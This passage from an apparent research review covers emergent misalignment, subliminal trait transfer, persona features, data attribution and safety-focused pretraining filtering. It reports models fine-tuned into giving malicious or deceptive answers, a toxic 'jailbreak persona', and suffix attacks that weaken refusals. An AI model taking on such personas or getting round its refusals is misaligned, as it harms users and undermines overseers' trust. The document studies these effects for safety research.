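Most experiments with open models use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The rank sets the size of the add-on. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report that the effect is strongest at intermediate ranks and disappears when all the parameters are trained. Tang and colleagues did find transfer after training all the parameters, but only in their small Pythia model.

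The effect also depends on the prompt. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models, using Qwen's usual system prompt, on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. At the best rank, the students mentioned wolves 50.4 percent of the time, up from 8.9 percent. With an empty system prompt, the rate was only 12.9 percent. Vo and colleagues' tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls without the system prompt, although their internal activity still showed a trace of the preference. A test that uses only one prompt could therefore miss the trait or exaggerate its importance.

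### How reliable the tests are

Small choices in grading can change a misalignment rate more than threefold. Gupta and colleagues scored the same set of answers several times, varying the judge model and whether a score exactly at the threshold counted as misaligned. The rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. Two studies that report rates of 5 and 10 percent may therefore have observed the same behavior.

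Unusual but harmless data can also produce misaligned answers. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on unpopular artistic tastes and, separately, on crude toilet humor. Afterward, 5.88 percent of its coherent answers were graded as misaligned in the first case and 4.52 percent in the second. These rates are close to the 6 percent that Betley and colleagues found on their 48 questions, though the models and the grading differ. Fine-tuning on any strange data may weaken a model's safety training somewhat, in which case the misaligned answers need not come from anything the data taught it about bad intent.

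In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide similar evidence with text written by people. They trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions from a question-and-answer site. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too, so the quality of the answers can explain only the difference between the two.

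Domingues and colleagues designed EMERGE to separate these explanations. For 12 of the 13 datasets, they also trained a control model on the same questions with good answers. The controls showed almost no shift, so fine-tuning on these subjects does not cause misalignment by itself. This is consistent with the results for artistic tastes and toilet humor, because good answers to ordinary questions are close to what the model would have written anyway. A stricter control would use harmless answers that are as unusual as the harmful ones.

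Incoherence is harder to rule out. In six of the eight models, the share of coherent answers fell by more than 10 points. The benchmark excludes incoherent answers, so its rates describe only the coherent ones, which may not be typical. But Qwen3 8B, which lost the most coherence, showed only a moderate increase in misbehavior, so incoherence alone can't explain the results.

The benchmark also shows that the usual test, the original eight questions, can miss changes in specific behaviors. Across 104 combinations of model and dataset, the rate on those questions correlated strongly with the average shift (0.84), so it is a reasonable measure of overall change, but it explained only 28 percent of the variation in deception. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a rate of 0.00 on the eight questions, although discrimination had shifted by 0.18. Each combination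 was trained only once, and the rate on the eight questions had no baseline from before fine-tuning.

#### Mixing in ordinary data

Developers rarely fine-tune a model on a single kind of flawed answer, so Wang and colleagues tested a more realistic mix. They replaced some of the bad answers with correct ones from the same domain and kept the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the health answers were wrong, but for code it appeared only at 75 percent. The researchers warn that these percentages are not safe limits, because earlier research changed models with much smaller shares of poisoned data.

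They also found the misalignment easy to reverse. They took the model trained on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, which lowered its misalignment rate to 0.1 percent. Training it on correct health advice instead lowered the rate to 0.5 percent but did less to stop it from writing insecure code.

Graham and colleagues report that the ideological shift survived mixing with generic data. The two results are compatible, because correct health advice contradicts wrong health advice, whereas generic examples don't address economic policy. The content of the added data may matter as much as the amount.

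Released models, which train on many kinds of data at once, also use learned behaviors in the wrong place, such as refusing or writing code when the request doesn't call for it. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes an automated search for such failures, which found them in every model tested, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Most of the failures are quirks rather than signs of malice. Because the search looked for prompts that cause them, it cannot show how often users encounter them. The results do suggest that training on a varied mixture does not limit each learned behavior to the domain it was learned in.

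### From a fine-tuning set to a pretraining corpus

These experiments provide little evidence about how much a model's values would change if developers removed insecure code from its pretraining data. Insecure code is only part of the code in a pretraining corpus, and code is only part of the corpus. The rest includes secure programs, bug reports and explanations of how to avoid such flaws. In the fine-tuning experiment, by contrast, all 6,000 answers contained insecure code, and the model had no later training to counteract them.

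Fine-tuning examples are also presented as the assistant's own answers, so the model learns from them how the assistant behaves. Pretraining documents come from millions of authors, and a model can learn that some programmers write insecure code without treating itself as one of them. In the second control by Betley and colleagues, changing the request was enough to remove most of the effect, which supports this distinction. Documents about AI systems may be an exception, because they describe the kind of character the model will later play.

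The experiments are more informative about the associations a model already has. A few thousand programs can't teach a model about dictators, so the connection between insecure code and malice must have existed before fine-tuning, and it probably came from pretraining. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this. Fine-tuned models tended to behave worst on the questions where the pretrained model had also done badly, although the average correlation was only about 0.3. If pretraining creates these associations, different pretraining text might limit how far the effects of bad fine-tuning data spread. Tice and colleagues made the one attempt described so far, but the documents about well-behaved AI that they added gave their models no consistent protection.

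Subliminal learning is a separate concern because training data increasingly includes text written by other models. A newly pretrained model usually starts from random parameters that no teacher shares, so the results from Tang and colleagues suggest that any transfer of traits would be weak. The risk is greater when a developer fine-tunes a model on text from another version of the same model, which is common in post-training. Filtering that text by subject or wording would not prevent the transfer.

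Researchers could measure the effect of flawed code in pretraining directly by training two models on corpora that differ only in whether the programs contain security flaws, giving both the same post-training, and testing them on subjects unrelated to code. The flawed programs would have to make up a realistic share of the corpus, because training mostly on insecure code would only repeat the fine-tuning experiment with more compute.

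## Tracing misaligned behavior to internal features and training examples

If narrow fine-tuning brings out associations that a model already has, those associations should be detectable inside the network. Researchers have looked for them there and tried to trace them to particular training documents.

### Directions, features and steering

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the list has 5,120 entries. A direction is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across these entries. Suppose there were only two entries, and the first tended to be higher and the second lower when the speaker in a text was reckless. The direction for recklessness would be (1, −1). To measure how strongly this direction is present, researchers multiply each activation by the matching entry in the direction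 and add the results, so activations of (3, 1) give 2 and activations of (1, 3) give −2.

A sparse autoencoder helps researchers find directions in a model's activations without knowing in advance what to look for. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild the activations using only a few features at a time from a set of many thousands or even millions, each with its own direction. People or other models label each feature based on the texts that activate it most, so the label is an interpretation and may be wrong.

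A feature that is active when a model misbehaves could be a side effect of the misbehavior. Steering tests whether it is a cause. While the model writes, researchers change its activations from $h$ to

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If a positive $\alpha$ makes an ordinary model misbehave and a negative one makes a misaligned model behave, the direction probably helps to produce the behavior. Steering too hard turns any model's answers into gibberish, so researchers usually limit the share of incoherent answers and steer along random directions for comparison.

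### Rival explanations of broad change

Wang and colleagues attribute emergent misalignment to personas, which are consistent characters that a model can imitate. During pretraining, a model learns to continue texts by many kinds of people, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens whatever makes bad advice more likely, including a malicious persona. That persona also behaves badly in other ways, so the model starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects.

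To test this, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had grown most after fine-tuning on bad advice, then steered with each one. The most important feature responds to quotes from morally questionable characters and to prompts that tell a chatbot to play an uninhibited character. Steering toward this "toxic persona" made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and steering away from it suppressed misbehavior in the fine-tuned models. Several other strong features related to sarcasm. The toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features caused factual errors. Untruthful and malicious answers can therefore have partly different causes in the same model.

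Anna Soligo and colleagues give another explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026). A model could fit a set of bad medical answers by learning to give bad advice only about medicine or in general. According to the summary in *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), Soligo and colleagues argue that the general solution is more stable, achieves a lower loss and has more influence on how the model handles pretraining text. Training can reach the narrow solution, but only with an additional penalty.

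In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (2026), Gouki Minegishi and colleagues propose that emergent misalignment comes from overlap between features. A network represents more features than its activations have entries, so the features' directions have to overlap. The overlap between two directions is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. If it is 0.3, strengthening one feature by 10 also raises the reading for the other by 3. Fine-tuning on data whose features lie close to toxic ones would therefore also strengthen the toxic ones.

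These explanations can all be partly true. A malicious persona might be the general solution that is easy to learn, and overlapping features might make it even easier. But the explanations suggest different remedies, such as suppressing the persona, penalizing changes in behavior outside the training task, or avoiding data that lies close to toxic features.

### Removing the persona during fine-tuning

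In July 2026, Nadaf published a direct test of whether the relevant structure exists before fine-tuning. He ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. He did this in four domains, including code, and found a small set of directions (a subspace) that they largely shared. The overlap between domains was 0.51, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces. About 82 percent of the shared part lay outside a similar subspace for writing style.

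He then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while projecting the subspace out of its activations. For a single direction $v$ of length 1, projection means

$$h' = h - (v^{\top}h)\,v.$$

In the example with two entries, this turns (3, 1) into (2, 2), so the reading for recklessness is 0. Ordinary fine-tuning made 27.7 percent of the model's answers misaligned. With the persona subspace removed, the rate was 0.0 percent, and with a random subspace of the same size removed, it was 27.5 percent. Adding the persona directions to the original model, before any fine-tuning, raised the rate from 0 to 45.4 percent as the strength increased, and nearly all of the answers remained coherent. Adding a random direction did not raise the rate.

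Nadaf's result favors the persona explanation, in which the model treats the bad examples as evidence about what kind of author it is imitating. He compares this with the explanation that broad misbehavior is a by-product of parameter changes that serve the narrow task. The persona explanation predicts that the relevant structure exists before fine-tuning and that removing or adding it changes the behavior, and he found both. But he did not test the other two explanations directly, and he suggests that an existing persona could be why the broad solution is easy to learn.

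The experiment also has a serious confound. With the subspace removed, the model did not learn to give bad advice even in the domain it was trained on, where the rate fell from 90 percent to zero. It therefore had no harmful behavior to generalize, whichever explanation is right. Nadaf acknowledges that he may have removed the model's ability to portray bad characters at all. He matched the random subspace for number of directions, but not for how much of the model's activity it carried.

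Removing the subspace was much less effective after fine-tuning. It eliminated only 36 percent of the misalignment, so by then the behavior may also have depended on other directions. The experiment doesn't establish where the persona came from, because Nadaf extracted it from a post-trained model. Repeating the extraction on the base model would show whether pretraining alone can produce it.

### Evidence against a single evil persona

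Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that how evil a fine-tuned model's answers are depends heavily on the prompt, whereas a model that had simply switched to an evil character should be about equally evil on most subjects. They took 822 real chatbot prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way and, before any fine-tuning, measured how far each prompt's activations were from the average activations of the fine-tuning data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the fine-tuning data drew more evil answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. Models that were prompted to act evil showed no such trend.

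The correlation uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer where it was strongest, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate. More open-ended prompts also tended to be closer to the three advice datasets, which could explain part of the effect for those datasets, but not for insecure code.

The format of the training data also mattered. The researchers rewrote bad medical advice as small programs that return the same advice, and rewrote insecure programs as advice about programming. The code versions caused roughly half as much misalignment as the advice versions with the same content.

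They also compared the directions that separate misaligned from aligned answers in models fine-tuned on different data. For Olmo 3.1, the medical-advice direction had a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the financial-advice direction but −0.04 with the insecure-code direction. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. Nadaf found very similar directions across his fine-tuned models, but all of them were trained on advice. However, he found a persona subspace that also covered code, perhaps because his prompts described the speaker explicitly.

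These results fit a weaker version of the persona explanation, in which fine-tuning strengthens several related characters and the context affects how strongly each one appears. They rule out a single on/off mechanism that works the same way for every dataset. Wang and colleagues also found that different datasets activate different combinations of features, and that the combination for insecure code was the most unusual.

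### From persona features to web documents

If personas come from pretraining, some kinds of pretraining documents should be responsible for them. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (August 2026) looked for these documents. They fine-tuned each of four open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security. For comparison, they fine-tuned copies on good answers in the same domains. The harmful answers produced misalignment rates of 17 to 35 percent, while the good answers produced almost no misalignment.

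The researchers used sparse autoencoders to compare each harmful version with its harmless counterpart, which cancels out changes that come only from the subject matter. Features for manipulation, sarcasm, role-play and requests to ignore safety rules were more active in the harmful versions, while features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity were less active. The researchers then steered the harmless versions with 126 features chosen for their suggestive labels. About a fifth of these features caused misalignment with at most 10 percent of answers incoherent. The table shows the strongest features in each model.

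| Model | Strongest feature | Misaligned answers with steering | After harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62% | 25–35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35% | 17–28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 25% | 23–27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16% | 21–27% |

The steering rates are the best of many attempts, so a typical feature has a smaller effect. In the three smaller models, the selected features reached an average of 2 to 5 percent, compared with at most 0.2 percent for randomly chosen features that had also changed during fine-tuning. How much a feature had changed did not predict how well it worked for steering. Steering could also reduce misalignment. In the Llama model trained on medical answers, strengthening a feature for the assistant's role lowered misalignment from 23 to 2 percent.

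#### One million documents

Vetter and colleagues then ranked one million web documents by how strongly they activated 23 of the features that had caused misalignment. They used documents from Olmo 3's pretraining mixture because the four models' own training data is not public, and they took equal numbers from each of 24 topics.

Many of the top documents were about villains, often on fan pages for fictional characters. Others were about domination and coercive control, including first-person accounts of abuse and stories of vigilantes who present violence as self-defense. The sarcasm-related features responded to a mocking tone rather than a subject, so their top documents covered many topics. Blogs and political opinion pieces were especially common among them. A filter that removed harmful subjects would miss many of the mocking documents, and it would also remove accounts by victims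 of abuse.

The researchers next tested whether the documents themselves could cause misalignment. For three features, they selected 1,000 high-ranking documents, had a language model write a matching question for each, and cleaned up the web formatting without changing the content or tone. Fine-tuning on these human-written texts did not reliably cause misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6 percent, in a Gemma 3 model that gave incoherent answers 32 percent of the time.

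They also had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. After training on these, Gemma 3 remained mostly coherent and gave misaligned answers 10.42 percent of the time, compared with 3.96 percent after training on synthetic pairs inspired by random documents. The content of the selected documents therefore mattered, but it had a clear effect only when a model rewrote it as an assistant's answers. Gemma 2 also reached 10.8 percent after training on synthetic pairs inspired by documents that activated Gemma 3's jailbreak feature.

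The difference could come from the form of the answers or from some property of model-written text. Both are possible because pairing a web page with a question doesn't make the page a natural answer. The experiment by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues suggests that form matters, because human-written chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site still caused some misalignment. But in Wang and colleagues' experiments, human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Fine-tuning on human-written answers with the same content as Vetter and colleagues' synthetic ones would distinguish between the two explanations.

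#### Why the link to pretraining is correlational

A document can activate a feature without having helped to create it. A model might learn its idea of a villain from novels, and the feature for that idea would still respond to a fan page the model had never seen. The ranking shows what kind of text activates the features, but it does not show which text produced them, because the ranked documents may not have been in the four models' training data.

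The fine-tuning experiments don't fill this gap, because they trained finished assistants on 1,000 examples or fewer. Human-written villain stories did little at that stage, but that is weak evidence about their effect during pretraining, when the model is still learning what villains are like. A causal test would remove such documents from one model's pretraining data and an equal amount of random text from another's, then fine-tune both on bad advice. Tice and colleagues came closest to this test by filtering out text about AI. The resulting model was no more resistant to emergent misalignment than their others, but the filter would have left most stories about human villains in the data.

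### Attributing a concept instead of one answer

Researchers can trace misalignment to fine-tuning examples more reliably than to pretraining documents, because it is practical to remove the examples and retrain. Influence functions usually score the examples against a single output, which represents a general tendency poorly. In one test in *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), a model had answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Influence functions linked the answer to training examples about legal terms and tax relief.

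Kowal and colleagues therefore replaced the output in the influence formula with the strength of a direction, such as one for evil:

$$f(\theta) = v^{\top}a(x,\theta),$$

where $a(x,\theta)$ stands for the model's activations on a test prompt $x$. For the revenge question, the method instead found examples about slavery, criminality and conspiracy theories. They also tried a much cheaper shortcut, which simply measures how strongly each training example activates the direction.

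To compare the methods with ordinary influence functions, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on four datasets: strange opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and incorrect mathematics. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples, removed those at the top or bottom, and retrained. Concept Influence separated harmful from harmless influence best on all four datasets. Training on only the top-ranked 10 to 20 percent of examples could make the model more evil than training on the full dataset. The shortcut was about 20 times faster and often competitive, but it sometimes failed completely on the mathematics data, which had little in common with the test questions.

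The shortcut did best on real conversations written by volunteers. Training on the whole collection raised a base model's score for handling conversations from 38 to 67, but raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on the 5 percent that the shortcut ranked safest produced the same conversation score and an evil score of 0.8. The evil scores were all very low, so the reduction in training data is more impressive than the improvement in safety.

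### Whether all bad examples matter equally

Because half of each synthetic dataset was harmless, a method could do well by separating harmless examples from harmful ones. In September 2026, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues asked in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* whether attribution can also rank examples that are all harmful. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, then used different methods to choose a fifth of them to remove, retraining 12 times for each method. Their main baseline was WildGuard, a model that rates how harmful a text is.

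| Examples removed (20 percent) | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None, or chosen at random | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | About 45% |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47% |

The examples differ in their effects, and influence scores predicted the differences better than harmfulness ratings did. Some of the difference comes from how strongly the model learned the task. After training on only the least influential fifth of the examples, the model gave bad advice in the trained domain just under 80 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent after training on the full dataset.

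For a developer who wants to prevent misalignment, finding all the bad advice is more useful than ranking it by influence. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples lowered the misalignment rate by only 5 points, and training on a random 5 percent produced about as much misalignment as training on the full set. When the researchers mixed good advice with bad, which is the more common situation, WildGuard worked about as well as influence functions.

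The rankings also differed between models. Influence scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were 0.3 to 0.6 for most pairs on car advice, and sometimes negative for career or education advice. Filtering with another model's scores usually worked less well than filtering with the model's own. The most influential examples tended to be more confident and more clearly wrong, but selecting examples by these properties changed misalignment less than selecting them by influence. The researchers have no convincing explanation for why some examples matter more.

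### Gradients before and after fine-tuning

In October 2026, Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients connect insecure code to the unrelated misbehavior it causes. For each of the 6,000 insecure programs from the original experiment and 6,000 similar secure ones, they measured how closely the program's gradient matched the gradients of harmful answers that the fine-tuned model had given to non-programming questions. They reported the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen insecure program scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

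| Model | Before fine-tuning on insecure code | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |

The connection was strong in the fine-tuned Mistral model, weak in the other fine-tuned model, and close to chance in both original models. A developer therefore could not have used the method to identify the insecure code as a risk before training. Even the Mistral result is hard to interpret, because the fine-tuned model had already trained on the insecure programs and not on the secure ones, which alone could make the gradients of the two sets differ. A comparison with harmless answers from the same model would show whether the match is specific to misbehavior. The researchers did not retrain the models without the highest-scoring programs.

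They did retrain in a more practical test on Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 instruction examples. Using a small Qwen model, they removed the 20 percent of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of known unsafe answers. They then trained several models on the rest and measured how often an attack succeeded. The attack adds characters to a harmful request that are chosen to make the model comply. The baselines removed the same share of examples at random, by a judge model's ratings, or with an earlier gradient method.

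| Model | All data | Random | Judge model | Earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

The new method had the lowest attack rate for every model, averaged over three training runs, and left other abilities mostly unchanged. This is good evidence that gradients can be used to find harmless-looking examples that weaken refusals, but resistance to attacks is only one part of a model's values. More filtering also isn't always better, since removing 40 percent of the data gave a worse result for the Llama 1B model than removing 20 percent.

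It is less clear what the removed examples have in common. They more often contained simple programming tasks and crashed programs. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may teach a model to comply immediately, but they have not tested this. The filter also removed about 40 percent of the examples in two datasets meant to improve safety. Some of those examples may have resembled the unsafe answers only because they covered the same subjects.

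### The limits of attribution in reinforcement learning

After reinforcement learning, developers want to know which of the model's own attempts taught it an unwanted behavior. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) built BehaviorTrace, a test of attribution methods in which the correct answer is known. He taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to reply to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". A few worked examples introduced the association, and during the first 200 of 1,000 training steps, some attempts containing "QZXBT" received a bonus reward. A good attribution method should rank those attempts highest.

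In an earlier version of the setup, Nautiyal retrained the model without the attempts that had received the bonus, and the rate of the behavior fell by 15 to 35 percentage points. Leaving out the same number of random attempts changed nothing. The next table shows how many of the top-ranked attempts had received the bonus. One baseline ranks attempts by gradient size alone, without any information about the behavior.

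| Ranking method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the behavior's gradient | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| Size of the gradient alone | 42% | 40% | 39% |
| Random | 9% | 10% | 8% |

Gradient similarity seems to work, but gradient size works about as well. This is because the training method compares several attempts at the same prompt and changes the model only if their rewards differ. The bonus creates such differences, so steps with bonuses have large gradients, whatever the behavior was. Among the steps in which the model learned something, no method did better than chance, which was almost inevitable because all the attempts in a step shared one gradient.

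Nautiyal therefore computed separate gradients for new attempts generated from a saved copy of each model. He tested whether attempts with the behavior scored higher on gradient similarity than attempts without it, after adjusting for the probability the model assigned to each text. The AUC was 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in the three runs. When he generated a fresh set of attempts from the second model, its AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which is indistinguishable from guessing. With results this variable, a single run could have suggested either that gradient similarity helps identify the behavior or that it doesn't.

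The experiment covers one small model and one made-up word, "QZXBT", so attribution might work better or worse for a behavior such as deception. The word should be an easy case, though, because it is always spelled the same way. The most promising signal came from the word's tokens, whose gradients matched the target in all three runs. The match disappeared in the gradient of the whole response, to which those few tokens contribute little. Scoring short passages may therefore work better than scoring whole attempts, at least for behaviors that appear in a few words.

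## Removing, adding and rewriting data to shape dispositions

Tracing a behavior to its training documents helps a developer only if changing the documents changes the behavior. Developers can remove documents, add new ones or rewrite existing ones, and researchers have tested all three by pretraining models from scratch. Most of these experiments measure what a model knows, how toxic its answers are or whether it complies with harmful requests, and none of the main ones measures honesty.

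### Removing knowledge

Removing data works best on knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model ignorant of facts related to biological weapons, even if someone later trained it on them. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. They used a language model to compile a blocklist of technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The stronger of two filters removed the 8.42 percent of pretraining documents with at least two of these terms. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so this is a fixed-budget comparison.

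The test used harmless questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. When the filtered models had to rate each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance, and their performance on unrelated subjects did not measurably drop. They also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid those later safeguards but left the filtered models as ignorant as before.

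The main failure of filtering is that the filtered models still answered well when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so a search tool could make up for much of what they had not learned. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents with false biology that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written. These gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on them often raised the filtered models' scores.

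Removing whole documents also discards a lot of harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. A small classifier marked the medical tokens. In the more thorough version, they replaced each marked token with a placeholder and did not train the model to predict it.

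The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. For both methods, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models got larger. Scores on two medical exams fell to around chance. Scores in biology, which borders on medicine, fell slightly, while scores in other sciences and the humanities held steady.

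Rathi and Radford then taught the models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained without medical tokens refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and rarely refused other requests. The model with whole documents removed from its data refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. So a model can learn to refuse questions on a subject it knows little about, but how well it learns this depends on how the data was filtered.

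### Removing toxic text

Toxicity is closer to a disposition than medical knowledge is, and filtering has had mixed effects on it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reported that models trained on heavily filtered text produced the least toxic language but were the worst at recognizing it. That could make them harder to correct later.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this possibility with one-billion-parameter models. They used the same amount of C4, a cleaned web corpus, in every mixture (about 20 billion tokens) and varied how much text they added from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, up to a quarter of the data. They trained two models on each mixture, then tried to make the models less toxic with methods including steering, an instruction in the prompt, and training on pairs of better and worse answers. The table compares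 the clean mixture with the one containing 10 percent 4chan. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and a higher loss means the model predicts ordinary text less well.

| Correction | Toxicity, clean | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
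| Pairs of answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model before any correction, but less toxic after each type of correction. The difference was tiny with fine-tuning on example answers and very large with weak steering, which hardly raised the loss. Strong steering nearly eliminated toxicity but raised the 4chan model's loss much more. When 4chan made up more than 10 percent of the training data, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below the clean model's.

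Li and colleagues attribute the result to how networks store concepts. A model trained on little toxic text may represent toxicity along a direction that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so pushing the model away from toxicity disturbs those concepts too. More toxic examples give toxicity a more distinct direction. In support of this, simple classifiers applied to the models' activations detected toxic text better after the models were trained on 4chan data, by about 1 percentage point on average.

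The experiment adds forum posts to C4 but has no control that adds the same amount of harmless text. The posts contain more slang and argument than C4, as well as more abuse. Adding posts from a politer forum instead would show how much of the benefit depends on the toxicity.

### Why facts and dispositions may respond differently

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise knowledge because only a small part of the corpus contains it. A model can't work out how a particular virus mutates from unrelated text. Toxicity and compliance with harmful requests don't require precise knowledge, so a model can pick them up from text that no filter would catch. A model may also need examples of bad behavior to recognize what later training is meant to discourage.

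Rathi and Radford add that one reason refusal training worked in their case is that a model with no medical training can refuse medical questions simply by noticing unfamiliar words. Toxic remarks mostly consist of ordinary words, so a model that has never seen those words used abusively can't recognize the remarks this way. Unfamiliar words were also less useful for finer distinctions. Their filtered models could tell medicine from other subjects but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease.

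Both explanations are plausible, but neither group tested them by removing facts and bad behavior from the same corpus and attacking the resulting models in the same way. The studies differ in model size, filters and tests as well as in what they removed. The model that Tice and colleagues trained without text about AI is a partial exception. It picked fewer misaligned actions, although their filter removed factual text as well as portrayals of behavior.

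### Rewriting harmful text and adding refusals

If a model benefits from knowing about harmful behavior, a developer could keep the information but change how the text presents it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). They had a language model rewrite moderately harmful pages to add context and warnings. One rewrite turned a page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. For the most harmful pages, they wrote dialogues in which an assistant refuses a related request and explains why, then turned those dialogues into articles on ethics.

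They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on these data and gave them all the same post-training, which included refusals. Every model then refused almost all harmful requests. Differences appeared only after the researchers fine-tuned the models on GSM8K's word problems. Fine-tuning on harmless data like this often weakens refusals. The table shows how often harmful requests then succeeded, along with scores on general benchmarks. Each of the last two rows adds to the row above it.

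| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded | Average of nine benchmarks | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All web text | 38.8% | 42.8 | 7.0 | 35.2 |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7 | 5.7 | 34.6 |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% | 43.5 | 7.7 | 33.0 |
| Refusals and ethics articles added | 20.0% | 42.9 | 4.7 | 33.3 |

Training only on the safest pages made the model slightly easier to misuse, which fits the results for toxic text. Rewriting helped somewhat, as the refusals lowered the rate to 25.1 percent and the ethics articles lowered it to 20.0 percent. The average benchmark score hardly changed, but scores on mathematics and trivia each fell by about 2 points. Losses of that size could be noise in models this weak at mathematics.

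Finally, the researchers inserted a special marker at random points in harmful passages during pretraining. While the finished model writes, a search procedure called SafeBeam compares several continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the marker. This lowered the success rate to about 8 percent. When the researchers introduced the marker only in fine-tuning, the rate was about 30 percent, so early exposure did matter here. The protection also depends on SafeBeam, which anyone with a copy of the model can leave out.

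Much of the improvement is near transfer, because the added dialogues show an assistant refusing harmful requests and the test measures the same behavior. Deliberate attacks also remained a problem. When O'Brien and colleagues tested models released by Maini and colleagues, the filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones. A prompt filled with examples of compliance could still make them answer harmful requests.

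#### When to introduce the safety data

The same research group then tested when in pretraining this material should appear (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*). They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. One schedule included the rewritten pages, refusals and markers from the start. The others began with only safe text and added this material after 20 percent of training, after 60 percent, or never.

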